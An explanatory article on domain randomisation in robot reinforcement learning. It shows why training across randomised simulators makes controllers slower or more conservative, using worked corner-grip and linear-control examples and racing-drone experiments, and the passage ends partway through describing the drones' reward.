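# Robustness versus performance in reinforcement learning: why randomised training can make a policy slower or more conservative

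## Randomised training and how its cost is measured

Domain randomisation trains a robot's controller in many versions of a simulator, rather than in one that imitates the robot as exactly as possible. The robot's weight, the floor's friction and the motors' response time vary from run to run. A controller that works across these versions has a good chance of working on the real robot, whose exact friction and motor response nobody knows. Controllers trained this way have transferred to real drones, walking robots and robot hands without further training.

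Randomised training can make a controller conservative, meaning that it gives up speed or precision on the machine it actually runs on to keep a margin against conditions that may never arise. For example, a controller that must also manage on ice may walk gingerly on dry ground. The loss in performance can look larger or smaller depending on how one measures it, and some of the obvious measurements give the wrong answer.

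### Learning in a simulator

The training is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. Many times a second, the controller receives the state of the machine (for a drone, its position, speed, tilt and rate of turn) and responds with an action, such as a command to each of the four motors. The simulator computes what happens next and returns a reward, a number calculated with a formula the engineers wrote beforehand. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) rewarded a racing drone for every metre it moved closer to the next gate, subtracted a little for spinning fast, and took off ten points for a collision. An episode is one attempt, up to a crash or a time limit, and the return is the sum of its rewards. The policy is the learned rule that turns states into actions, usually a neural network. The usual training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation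 (PPO), runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, makes the actions that did better than expected more likely, and limits how far any one update can move the network.

Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, attribute simulator errors to physical effects missing from the model, poor estimates of its parameters, and the simulation of time in discrete steps. For example, simulators often underestimate friction, and the policy then issues motor commands too weak to move the real robot. Training makes the problem worse because it reinforces any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that works only because of a flaw in the simulator. The difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on the real robot is called the reality gap.

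Domain randomisation attacks the gap by spreading the training over many simulators. Write ξ (the Greek letter xi) for the list of numbers that define one simulator: masses, friction coefficients, motor delays. The score of a policy π in that one simulator is its expected return:

$$J(\pi,\xi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward for that pair, and $T$ is the number of steps in the episode. The discount factor γ, a number usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for slightly less. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over chance, such as random starting positions and sensor noise. Randomised training then looks for the single policy with the highest average score:

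$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[J(\pi,\xi)\right]$$

where $p$ is the probability distribution from which the training program draws its simulators.

Most of the difficulty lies in choosing $p$. Engineers often let each parameter vary uniformly within some percentage of its measured value, and He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, find that the choice of ranges remains largely empirical. They usually draw ξ once per episode and then hold it fixed. Muratore and colleagues give the example of a simulated stack of cubes. If the cubes' sizes were redrawn at every instant, the cubes would lose contact or overlap, which would produce movement that no real stack would show. The policy therefore controls one fixed machine in each episode, but nothing in its inputs identifies which one. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real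 Transfer*, treat this as a decision problem with a hidden variable. The best policy for such a problem generally needs memory, since the machine's earlier responses help identify it.

### What can vary

*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) divides randomised training into dynamics randomisation and visual randomisation. Training can also vary the task, and the three approaches have different drawbacks.

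Dynamics means mass, inertia, friction, motor strength and delay. The best action usually depends on these hidden values. A heavy drone has to brake earlier than a light one with the same motors, so a policy that cannot tell them apart will brake too early for the light drone or too late for the heavy one.

Randomising appearance is less harmful to performance. *Deep Drone Racing* (Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) varied the lighting, viewpoint, background and look of the gates in the images used to train a network to steer a racing drone. The network learned by imitating an automatic expert, not by reinforcement learning. In conditions absent from the training data, it performed up to 300 per cent better in simulation and up to 36 per cent better in real flights than the team's earlier system. Lighting doesn't change where a gate is, so a policy that ignores it loses nothing in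 principle, though the learning problem is harder. Sensor noise and delay, however, take information away, and a drone with an imprecise estimate of where the gate is has good reason to stay clear of the gate's edges.

Loquercio and colleagues also varied the task by moving the gates and training one network on all the layouts. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, writes the same averaged objective, but averages over goals instead of simulators. When the task varies, the policy can normally observe what has changed, because its inputs include the position of the next gate. Any performance it loses relative to a network trained for a single track must therefore come mostly from fitting many tracks into one network, or from inputs that cover only the next gate or two.

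### One policy against many

Suppose a drone carries a light battery half the time and a heavy one the other half, and only three policies are available. The returns are invented.

| Policy | Light battery | Heavy battery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for the light battery | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Specialist for the heavy battery | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Compromise | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |

Randomised training produces the compromise policy, which averages 6.5. An operator who could check the battery and load the matching specialist would average 9, so using one policy for both lowers the average by 2.5.

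That cost can be zero but never negative, and the proof is short. Take any single policy. In a given simulator its return cannot exceed that of the best policy for that simulator, since it was itself a candidate. This holds in every simulator, so it holds for the average, and it holds for every single policy, so it holds for the best one:

$$\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[J(\pi,\xi)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[\max_{\pi} J(\pi,\xi)\right]$$

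On the left side, the policy is chosen before the simulator is drawn, while on the right side it is chosen afterwards. The two sides are equal only if a single policy is best in almost every simulator, as happens when the varying parameter doesn't affect the best action.

Operations researchers have long called the right-hand side the "wait-and-see" solution. Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues (2021) explain in *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models* that it is at least as good as deciding in advance. The difference between the two is called the expected value of perfect information. *Modeling and Optimizing Resource Allocation Decisions through Multi-model Markov Decision Processes* (2020) computes this difference for a set of planning problems with 200 scenarios each and finds that it averages 7.88 per cent of the single policy's value.

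The inequality describes an average, but a robot's owner cares about one machine. Chen and colleagues therefore define the gap on the real machine as the best return any policy could get on it minus the return of the policy in question. Averaging this gap over all the simulators gives exactly the cost above. In the battery example, the compromise policy has a gap of 3 with the light battery and 2 with the heavy one.

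The inequality doesn't settle practical questions because it compares the best possible policies, and training only approximates those. A trained generalist can therefore beat a trained specialist. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three randomisation ranges for a walking humanoid. The error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow range, 0.20 with the middle one and 0.27 with the wide one. The increase from the middle to the wide range fits the idea that wider randomisation makes a policy more conservative, but the narrow range had the largest error.

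The performance loss also depends on which policies are considered. A policy with memory can work out during the episode which machine it is controlling. Chen and colleagues prove that for a finite set of clearly different simulators, in which every state can be reached from every other, the total loss grows no faster than the cube of the logarithm of the episode's length. The loss per step therefore approaches zero as episodes get longer.

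### Measuring the cost fairly

To measure how randomised training affects performance, both policies have to run in the same test conditions. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) trained a simulated quadrotor to balance an inverted pendulum, once with fixed parameters and once with mass, inertia and motor response varying by up to 10 per cent. Returns during training averaged 428 for the fixed version and 398 for the randomised one, and they concluded that the randomised agent "learned more conservatively". But the two policies earned those returns in different simulators. On the same 1,000 randomised episodes, the fixed policy scored 440 and the randomised policy 643. The randomised policy's return was therefore 7 per cent lower in training but 46 per cent higher in the shared test.

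Even that test doesn't show how much performance randomisation sacrifices, because it used the conditions the randomised policy had trained for. Haridevan and colleagues report no run of both policies on the nominal model, the simulator with every parameter at its best estimate. Lee recommends testing at the nominal settings and also at parameter values held out of training. The nominal test measures how much performance is lost if the model is right, and the held-out test gives some idea of how much robustness is gained.

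A difference between policies can also be due to chance. In a separate experiment, Haridevan and colleagues trained five hovering policies that differed only in the random seed, and the standard deviation of the final returns was 7 per cent of the mean, about as large as the difference between the two logs. Randomised training also generally takes longer, so with a fixed training budget, part of an apparent loss in performance may be due to unfinished learning.

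A specialist's score in its own simulator also tends to overstate its performance across the full distribution of simulators. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, use a version of the same inequality to show that a policy optimised on a few sampled simulators scores higher on them, on average, than across the whole distribution.

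A policy's speed is hard to interpret without its crash rate. Ferede and colleagues ran each of their racing policies 1,000 times in simulation from identical starting conditions. On the larger of their two drones, the policy trained without randomisation passed 59 gates per run and crashed in 2.0 per cent of runs, while the policy trained with 30 per cent randomisation passed 49 and crashed in 0.1 per cent. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious a crash would be. Average lap time can hide crashes if it counts only completed laps. Reward is not a substitute for speed either. In real flights of the same drone, the policy trained with 10 per cent randomisation earned the highest reward, but the one trained with 20 per cent passed slightly more gates (48 or 49, against 46 or 47).

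An unrandomised policy may fail on hardware, which leaves no valid baseline for measuring the speed lost to randomisation. Ferede and colleagues' unrandomised policy passed 8, 13 and 8 gates in three flights on the real drone, but 59 or 60 when they replayed those flights in simulation. Every randomised policy was slow compared with the unrandomised policy in simulation, but that policy could not fly the course on the real drone. The speed actually lost to randomisation is the gap between a randomised policy and the fastest policy that finishes on the real machine. That gap is harder to measure because someone has to build the fastest policy first.

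### Where the idea came from

Randomised simulation is older than deep learning. In 1995 Nick Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to simulated sensors and actuators while a robot's controller was learning. Muratore and colleagues call the result arguably the first transfer from simulation to reality in robotics. Later methods instead change the simulator's parameters directly.

He and Xu recount several early results. In 2016, Fereshteh Sadeghi and Sergey Levine flew a real quadrotor with a policy trained on randomised synthetic scenes. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector on synthetic images with random textures and lighting, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. In 2018, Xue Bin Peng and colleagues extended the method to mass, friction, damping and delay for a robot arm that pushed objects. OpenAI's robot hand appeared the same year.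 But Jie Tan and colleagues found, also in 2018, that randomising the dynamics was not enough to get a four-legged robot walking. They had to improve the model of its motors first and randomise only the uncertainty that remained.

The worry about conservative controllers comes from control theory, where the earlier problem was controllers that tolerated too little error in their models. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, date the turn towards robustness to 1975, when the dominant design method computed the feedback rule that was optimal for a given mathematical model. In simulations of moderately rough seas, one such controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly. In 1978 John Doyle showed with a simple counterexample that an optimal controller of this kind can have almost no tolerance for error in its model. Control theorists turned to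 robustness, meaning guarantees that hold for every model within a stated set of errors, and by 1980 several were already working to make the new stability tests less conservative.

Averaging over models came later, as a milder alternative to guarding against the worst case. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) place domain randomisation between trusting the estimated model completely and preparing for the worst model in the set. They study linear systems with a quadratic cost, where the mathematics is tractable, and derive an upper limit on the randomised controller's excess cost compared with the best controller for the true system. One term in that limit multiplies the variance of the randomised parameters by the sensitivity of the controller's cost to errors in them. A wide range therefore raises the limit a lot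 only for parameters to which the cost is sensitive. If the engineer matches the range to the uncertainty left after $N$ experiments on the real system, the excess cost falls in proportion to $1/N$, and no method can improve on that rate.

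## Two small problems that show why a policy holds back

A controller that cannot measure some condition, such as the grip of a road, has to act the same way whatever that condition is. The best it can do is choose an action that is acceptable across all the conditions it cannot tell apart, even though a different action would be better in the condition it is actually in. Lee writes that a robot policy trained across widely different dynamics may favour actions that are safe over the whole range, and so behave conservatively even on the nominal robot.

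Two problems small enough to solve by hand show where a policy's caution comes from and how much it reduces performance. Hedging makes the policy slower in one problem but makes it push harder in the other, so a conservative policy is not necessarily a gentle one.

### A corner with unknown grip

A car going round a bend of radius $r$ at speed $v$ needs a sideways acceleration of $v^2/r$. Its tyres can supply at most $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the grip between tyre and road and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The car therefore slides off the bend if it goes faster than $\sqrt{\mu g r}$, which is about 14 metres per second when $r$ is 20 metres and $\mu$ is 1.

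Suppose the engineer has measured the grip but trusts the measurement only to within plus or minus $p$. The simulator draws a grip uniformly from that range at the start of each episode, nothing in the policy's inputs reveals it, and the policy sets one speed for the corner. To get rid of the units, let $v$ now stand for the speed as a fraction of the nominal top speed, and $m$ for the actual grip as a fraction of the nominal grip. The car holds the road whenever $v^2 \le m$. It earns $v$ for getting round and loses $C$ for a crash, so the average return is

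$$R(v) = v\,\Pr(m \ge v^2) - C\,\Pr(m < v^2)$$

Up to $v=\sqrt{1-p}$ the car never crashes, even on the slipperiest surface, and going faster is pure gain. Above that speed some surfaces throw it off, and the return becomes

$$R(v) = \frac{v\,(1+p-v^2) - C\,(v^2-1+p)}{2p}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dv} = \frac{1+p-3v^2-2Cv}{2p}$$

In this region $v^2$ is at least $1-p$, so the numerator of the derivative is at most $1+p-3(1-p) = 4p-2$. That is zero or negative for every $p$ up to 0.5, and a crash penalty only lowers it further. For these values of $p$, the best speed is therefore the highest one that is safe on the slipperiest surface in the range, even if the only penalty for a crash is the lost reward.

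| Grip varies by | Best single speed | Extra time in the corner | Average speed if the policy could measure the grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10% | 0.949 | 5.4% | 0.9996 |
| ±20% | 0.894 | 11.8% | 0.998 |
| ±30% | 0.837 | 19.5% | 0.996 |

The result is a little surprising, because the objective is an average and doesn't include any protection against the worst case. It happens because a crash loses far more reward than a little extra speed gains. With the 30 per cent range, raising the speed from 0.837 by 0.01 gains 0.01 on the surfaces where the car still holds. But the car now crashes on 2.8 per cent of surfaces and loses a reward of about 0.84 each time. That is an average loss of 0.024, more than twice the gain.

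The last column of the table separates the effect of varying grip from the effect of not knowing the grip. At the 30 per cent range, a policy that measured the grip and drove at the limit every time would average 0.996. It falls short of 1 only because the limit depends on the square root of grip, so slippery surfaces lower it slightly more than grippy ones raise it. The single speed averages 0.837, so nearly all of the loss comes from missing information. A policy that could detect the tyres starting to slip under braking could recover much of it, as robots that adapt while they run do with their own hidden conditions.

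If the grip runs uniformly from $m_1$ to $m_2$, the same derivation shows that the best speed is $\sqrt{m_1}$, which depends only on the bottom of the range, as long as the grippiest surface has no more than three times the grip of the slipperiest. Widening the range from 0.9–1.1 to 0.9–1.3 therefore does not slow the car, while lowering the bottom from 0.9 to 0.7 reduces the best speed by 12 per cent. When a designer chooses a symmetric range such as "plus or minus 30 per cent", the car's speed is set by how slippery a road that range includes. This changes when the range is very wide. At plus or minus 60 per cent with no crash penalty, the best speed is 0.73 and the car crashes on 11 per cent of surfaces, because slowing down for the slipperiest roads is no longer worthwhile.

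The 16 per cent of speed lost at the 30 per cent range is close to the share of gates that Ferede and colleagues' racing drone lost with the same amount of randomisation. The match is probably as much coincidence as physics, since the drone's course wasn't a single bend and its randomisation didn't involve tyre grip.

### Uncertainty without a sharp edge

The uniform range is artificial because it sets a hard limit on how slippery the surface can be, whereas real uncertainty tails off. Suppose instead that grip follows a bell curve with the same variance as the 30 per cent range, which gives a standard deviation of 0.173. Every speed then carries some risk, and the best speed depends on the penalty for a crash.

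| Crash penalty (1 = reward at nominal speed) | Best single speed | Crashes | Extra time in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 5.6% | 17% |
| 1 | 0.81 | 2.4% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.4% | 37% |

The crash penalty made no difference with the uniform range, but with the bell curve it more than doubles the time lost. At 0.837, the crash-free speed for the uniform range, the car slides off 4.2 per cent of the bell-curve roads. An engineer who reports only "30 per cent randomisation" leaves out the shape of the distribution and the size of the crash penalty in the reward, both of which set the policy's speed.

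He and Xu judge that this kind of conservatism helps when the target is unknown and failure has serious consequences, and wastes performance otherwise. In the table, the policy trained with a penalty of 10 takes 37 per cent longer than necessary if the real road has exactly the nominal grip. Whether that extra time was wasted depends on whether anyone could have known the grip beforehand.

Caution can also sacrifice very little performance. Li, Lan and Zhao (2022), in *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process*, construct a problem with one decision. Turning right gives an immediate reward of 1. Turning left starts a long chain of moves with a single reward at the end, worth 1.01 after discounting, so left is better by one per cent in the nominal model. They then add a one per cent chance of falling off the chain at each move. With 100 such moves, the agent reaches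 the reward only 37 per cent of the time, and the value of turning left drops to 0.37. Turning right therefore gives up one per cent in the nominal model but avoids losing almost two thirds in the slightly changed one. They attribute the fragility to sparse rewards, where the whole return depends on one reward at the end. Caution sacrifices more in the corner problem because the safe and fast speeds are far apart, so no action is nearly the best on every surface.

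### A drifting system

The other problem has no crash in it, only a number $x$ that somebody wants to keep near zero, such as a robot's sideways distance from its path. At each step the system multiplies $x$ by some factor $a$, adds the control $u$, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad u_t = -K x_t$$

If $a$ is above 1, errors grow unless the controller corrects them. The controller pushes back in proportion to the error, and the gain $K$ sets how hard. Each step adds a penalty of $x^2 + 10u^2$, which grows with both the error $x$ and the control effort $u$. Control engineers call this the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, and use it as a test bench because they can solve it exactly.

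Substituting the control gives $x_{t+1} = (a-K)x_t + w_t$. If $|a-K|$ is below 1 the errors die out, and the variance of $x$ settles at $1/(1-(a-K)^2)$. The average cost per step is then

$$J(K,a) = \frac{1+10K^2}{1-(a-K)^2}$$

As $|a-K|$ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the cost goes to infinity. This boundary corresponds to the edge of the road, and the system reaches it when the control is too weak. For $a=1.2$, any gain of 0.2 or less lets the errors grow without limit.

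For $a=1$, the best gain is 0.27, which gives a cost of 3.70. Now suppose $a$ is either 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability, fixed within an episode and hidden from the controller.

| Gain | Cost at $a=0.8$ | Cost at $a=1$ | Cost at $a=1.2$ | Average of 0.8 and 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27, best for $a=1$ | 2.41 | 3.70 | 12.78 | 7.59 |
| 0.42, best on average | 3.22 | 4.16 | 7.07 | 5.14 |
| 0.49, best for $a=1.2$ | 3.75 | 4.58 | 6.86 | 5.30 |
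| A separate best gain for each $a$ | 2.12 | 3.70 | 6.86 | 4.49 |

Randomisation raises the gain by half. This increases the cost on the nominal system by about 12 per cent, but reduces it from 12.8 to 7.1 at $a=1.2$. Compared with a controller designed for each system, the randomised controller's cost is 3 per cent higher at $a=1.2$ and 52 per cent higher at $a=0.8$, where there was never any danger.

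On the nominal system, the randomised controller holds $x$ closer to zero than the specialist does. The error part of the cost drops from 2.14 to 1.51, while the effort part rises from 1.56 to 2.64. Its motor commands would look aggressive. It is conservative only in the sense that it accepts a higher total cost on the nominal system to keep a safety margin on other systems it might have met. In both problems, the policy moves away from the conditions that lead to failure, which are high speed in the corner and weak control here.

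Narrowing the range reduces the loss proportionally more in the linear system than in the corner. If $a$ is 0.9 or 1.1 instead of 0.8 or 1.2, the best gain is 0.32 and the extra cost at $a=1$ is only 1.7 per cent, so halving the range cut the loss by a factor of seven. In the corner, going from 20 per cent to 10 per cent cut the lost time roughly in half. The linear system's cost is smooth near its best gain, so small deviations from that gain add almost no cost. The best speed in the corner is right at the limit beyond which performance drops sharply, and it shifts with that limit.

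### Which parameter is uncertain

The gain went up because the uncertainty was about $a$, how strongly errors persist. Uncertainty about the effect of the control itself can pull the other way. *Robust Learning-Based Control via Bootstrapped Multiplicative Noise* (2020) gives the optimal gain for a system whose parameters jitter at every step. For a single state, and for a control that enters with an average strength of 1, its formula reduces to

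$$K = \frac{a\,P}{R + P + \sigma_b^2 P}$$

where $R$ is the price of effort (10 in the example), $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the control's strength, and $P$ measures how expensive an error is in the long run. Doubt about the control's strength sits in the denominator and shrinks the gain. Doubt about $a$ enters only through $P$, which it makes larger, and a larger $P$ raises the gain. Put a standard deviation of 0.5 on $a$ in the example and the best gain goes from 0.27 to 0.40. Put the same standard deviation on the control's strength and it goes to 0.26.

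That comparison depends on the jitter. Randomised training usually fixes the parameters for a whole episode, and when the control strength is fixed at 0.8 or 1.2, the best gain is 0.271, almost unchanged from its starting value. Too weak a control is again the greater danger, which offsets the usual reason for restraint.

Economists found the same split in monetary policy, where $x$ is inflation, $a$ is its persistence, and the control is the interest rate. Brainard argued in 1967 that a central bank unsure of the effect of its own actions should respond less than it otherwise would, an idea that came to be called the Brainard conservatism principle. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces an exception to Craine in 1979, who showed that uncertainty about how long inflation persists can make the best response stronger. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain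 Parameters*, found this in a dynamic model, where the bank responds more aggressively to reduce uncertainty about future inflation, while uncertainty about the other parameters dampens the response.

### What the range costs as data accumulate

Both problems took the range as given. In practice an engineer can run experiments on the real machine and shrink it. Fujinami and colleagues, whose limit on the randomised controller's excess cost combines the variance of the range with the sensitivity of the control problem, worked out what happens as the experiments pile up. Leaving out the smaller terms, their bound for a system with true parameters $\theta^\star$ is

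$$C(K_{\mathrm{DR}},\theta^\star) - C(K^\star,\theta^\star) \;\le\; \frac{8\,\mathrm{tr}(H F^{-1})}{N} + 2\,\mathrm{tr}(V H)$$

$C$ is the average cost, $K_{\mathrm{DR}}$ the randomised controller and $K^\star$ the best controller for the true system. $N$ is the number of experiments, and $F$ measures how much information one experiment gives about the parameters. $V$ is the variance of the randomised parameters. $H$ is the sensitivity, which measures how steeply the cost curves upwards when the engineer designs a controller for slightly wrong parameters. The trace, tr, adds up the contributions of the individual parameters. The first term is the extra cost due to an imperfect estimate, and the second is the extra cost due to randomising around it.

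In the linear example, counting only the uncertainty in $a$, $H$ is about 46 and the variance is 0.04, so the second term comes to 3.7. The true excess cost was 0.45, so the bound depends on the right quantities but is about eight times too large.

Strictly, the proof doesn't cover the example, because it requires the whole range to be narrower than $1/256$ divided by the fifth power of a quantity that here equals the optimal cost, 3.70. That allows a range about six millionths wide, and the example's range is 0.4. The other assumptions are easier to meet in theory than on a robot. The system must be linear, the controller must see the full state, the range must centre on the estimate, there must be enough data, and the real system must belong to the family of models the engineer is fitting. Fujinami and colleagues point out that this last assumption leaves out a key reason randomisation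 succeeds in robotics, which is that it tolerates models of the wrong form.

Following the bound literally would mean not randomising at all, since setting $V$ to zero removes the second term. They reject this because it would leave no protection when data are scarce. Instead, they use the widest distribution that doesn't slow the long-run rate, which is uniform over the parameters still consistent with the data.

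They compare domain randomisation with certainty equivalence, which treats the estimate as exact, and robust control, which guards against the worst parameters in the range. Domain randomisation falls between the two.

One of their examples, a system with one state, shows how trusting the estimate can fail. The true $a$ is 1.05, the penalty on effort is very high (1,000 instead of 10), and the estimate is 1.01, an error of 4 per cent. The controller designed for 1.01 has a gain of 0.0424. On the real system $a-K$ is then 1.0076, so errors grow without limit and the cost is infinite. A robust controller designed over any range within 0.3 to 1.8 that contains the true value keeps the system stable.

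With plenty of data, the ranking changes. The bounds for randomisation and certainty equivalence have the same leading term, which adds up the sensitivities of the parameters. The leading term for robust control is larger because it multiplies the number of parameters by the largest sensitivity. In a system with 18 unknown parameters of which only one matters much, it is up to 18 times as large. Fujinami and colleagues believe the gap is real, but they have proved only upper bounds, so a better analysis of robust control could still close it.

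Their simulations match the ranking. On a linear system with three states, over 500 random repetitions, randomisation and robust control both stabilised the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence needed. Randomisation then improved faster than robust control and caught up with certainty equivalence. On a simulated pendulum, over 100 repetitions, randomisation again beat certainty equivalence when data were scarce and matched it later. Nobody has proved that randomisation has this early advantage, though. Their analysis could not rule out that, with a wide range, the randomised controller does badly close to the true system while doing well everywhere else. The $a=0.8$ column of the table matches this pattern.

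Their robust controller minimises the largest excess over each system's own best cost. In the two-system example this gives a gain of 0.37 and an extra 6 per cent at $a=1$. Minimising the largest cost instead gives a gain of 0.49 and an extra 24 per cent, because the system with $a=1.2$ has the highest cost whatever controller is used. Minimising the average cost gives a gain between the two, at 0.42. Whether worst-case training is more conservative than randomisation therefore depends on how the worst case is defined.

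There is a dial between average and worst case. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, describe it as the entropic risk,

$$\frac{1}{t}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\,tJ}\right]$$

which gives extra weight to expensive systems. As $t$ goes to zero it becomes the plain average, and as $t$ grows it approaches the worst case. In the example it would move the gain from 0.42 up to 0.49.

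The gains in the table are exact optima, which a learning algorithm might never reach. In the main result of that work, Fujinami and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the step-by-step improvement method central to reinforcement learning, does find the best average controller if the sampled systems are similar enough. The proof needs the systems to be extremely alike, but in their numerical experiments, differences between systems caused no failures as long as a single controller could stabilise them all. So at least in problems of this type, the conservatism comes from the objective, and longer training won't remove it. On a real pendulum balanced by a rotating arm, their randomised controller also succeeded more often than one designed by treating coarse measurements as exact.

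### Actions that are best nowhere

The gain of 0.42 is wrong for both systems, since the right gain is 0.14 for $a=0.8$ and 0.49 for $a=1.2$. With a continuous gain, this looks like an ordinary compromise, but the effect can be stranger in other cases.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, study an agent whose training leaves it unsure which of several environments it will face. They treat this as a decision problem with a hidden variable. As in randomised training, chance picks an environment at the start of each episode, and the agent never sees which. They call this problem the epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), "epistemic" because the agent lacks knowledge about the world. If the agent's beliefs about the environments are well founded, its average score in this problem equals its expected score when deployed.

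In an appendix, they prove that the best memoryless policy for such a problem can consist entirely of actions that are suboptimal in every environment (Proposition B.2). The proof is an example with two equally likely environments and three actions.

| Action | Environment A | Environment B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch 1 | +1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Switch 2 | −2 | +1 | −0.5 |

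A specialist for A always plays Switch 1, and a specialist for B always plays Switch 2. A policy that has to act the same way in both environments loses on average with either switch, so its best choice is to stay forever and earn nothing. Blending the two specialists' behaviour could not produce this policy, because neither specialist ever stays.

A related proposition of theirs is closer to the crash penalty. One action earns a reward of 1 in 99 per cent of environments and loses a larger amount in the other 1 per cent, while the alternative always gives zero. If the loss is greater than 99, always taking the first action is worse on average than choosing at random, even though it is the better action in 99 per cent of environments.

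A policy does much better if it can remember the reward it just received. It plays Switch 1 once. If it gets +1, it is in A and keeps playing Switch 1, and if it gets −2, it is in B and plays Switch 2 from then on. Over 100 steps it averages 98.5, against 100 for a specialist and 0 for the policy that stays. It falls short of the specialist only because its first move is wrong half the time. Ghosh and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, argue that memory helps because earlier responses reveal the hidden environment.

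They also tested this with a guessing game in which a network has to name the type of clothing in a picture. It loses one point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right or has had 20 tries. A network trained on 10,000 pictures with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm settles on one answer per picture, so on a new picture it is either right at once or repeats the same mistake for all 20 tries. Replacing its later guesses with random ones improved the score on new pictures, and so did working through the answers from most to least likely, though all three versions did equally well in training.

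Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 64 per cent to one answer and 36 per cent to another. Always guessing the more likely answer leads to 7.2 wrong guesses on average, while never repeating a wrong answer leads to 0.36. The best policy without memory guesses at random, in proportion to the square roots of the two probabilities. Here it picks the first answer 57 per cent of the time and the second 43 per cent, and makes 0.96 wrong guesses on average.

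Random behaviour is a poor substitute for memory, and it helps only at the right decisions. Increasing randomness everywhere, a common trick in training, is therefore not the same as hedging. In another of their constructions, the goal lies at the far left or far right of a branching tree, and any other end point sends the agent back to the top. The best memoryless policy chooses left or right with equal probability at the first branch and keeps going that way, so it reaches the goal half the time. If it also has a 10 per cent chance of a wrong turn at every later branch of a 20-level tree, it reaches the goal on fewer than 7 per cent of attempts.

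Something similar happens in the linear system. In *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026) let $a$ be either 1.1 or −1.1. Keeping $a-K$ between −1 and 1 requires a gain above 0.1 for one system and below −0.1 for the other, so no fixed gain stabilises both and the average cost is infinite. One step of memory fixes this. The rule $u_t = -0.21\,x_{t-1}$, which uses only the previous state, stabilises both systems. Without control, both systems multiply $x$ by $a^2 = 1.21$ over two steps, so $x_{t-1}$ can be used to predict $x_{t+1}$ without identifying the sign of $a$. Under this rule, errors shrink as combinations of powers of about 0.85 and 0.25 in one system, and of −0.85 and −0.25 in the other.

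For three or more systems, no general procedure can decide how much memory a controller needs, so Fujinami and colleagues start with the current state alone and add one past state at a time until training succeeds. On a simulated pendulum whose mass and length could each be anywhere from 0.5 to 5, the cost began to fall substantially only when the controller used five states. More flexible kinds of memory can do worse. With $a$ at 2 or −2, a weighted sum of the last five states got the cost down to 5.1, while a more general controller with an internal state got it down only to 21.8, because it was harder to train.

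A weighted sum of past states can't handle every hidden parameter. The paper's last example keeps $a$ at 1 and makes the control's effect either 1.1 or −1.1, so the same push can move the system in either direction. No linear controller can stabilise both cases, with or without memory. A person would give a push, watch which way $x$ went, and push the right way from then on. A linear rule can't reverse its response like this because it multiplies past states by fixed numbers. Doing so takes a nonlinear policy, such as a neural network with memory.

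## Racing quadcopters trained with 0 to 30 per cent randomisation

The simulator that Ferede and colleagues use for racing quadcopters has 23 unknown numbers, compared with one each for the corner and the drifting system. At Delft University of Technology, they trained the same small network at four levels of randomisation, flew every version on a real drone, and repeated all of this with a drone of a different size. They describe a trade-off in which policies trained without randomisation fail on the real drone, while more randomisation makes them more robust but slower. Most of the measurements fit that description, and the few that don't help explain the loss of speed.

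### The drones, the track and the training

The Delft drones are a 3-inch and a 5-inch quadcopter, named, as is usual in racing, for their propeller diameter. In the models the team fitted to manually piloted flights, the four motors at full speed produce thrust equal to 5.8 times the 3-inch drone's weight and 11 times the 5-inch drone's. The smaller drone's motors spin about 50 per cent faster and are less than half as effective at pitching it. Of the model's 23 parameters, 16 describe how strongly each motor rolls, pitches or yaws the drone, so the model can represent a drone whose motors differ slightly.

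The track is a figure of eight with seven square gates, each 1.5 metres wide. An episode starts one metre in front of a random gate and lasts up to 12 seconds, or 1,200 steps. It ends early if the drone hits the ground, misses a gate or leaves a box of 10 by 10 by 7 metres. The reward at step $k$ is

$$r_k = \begin{cases} -10 & \text{after a collision} \\ \lVert p_{k-1}-g\rVert - \lVert p_k-g\rVert - 0.001\,\lVert\Omega\rVert & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

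where $p_k$ is the drone's position, $g$ is the centre of the next gate and $\Omega$ is the drone's rate of rotation. Hitting the ground or leaving the box counts as a collision. The ten points are the smaller part of what a crash costs. A fast policy earns about eight points a second, so a crash halfway through an episode also forfeits around 50 points of future reward.

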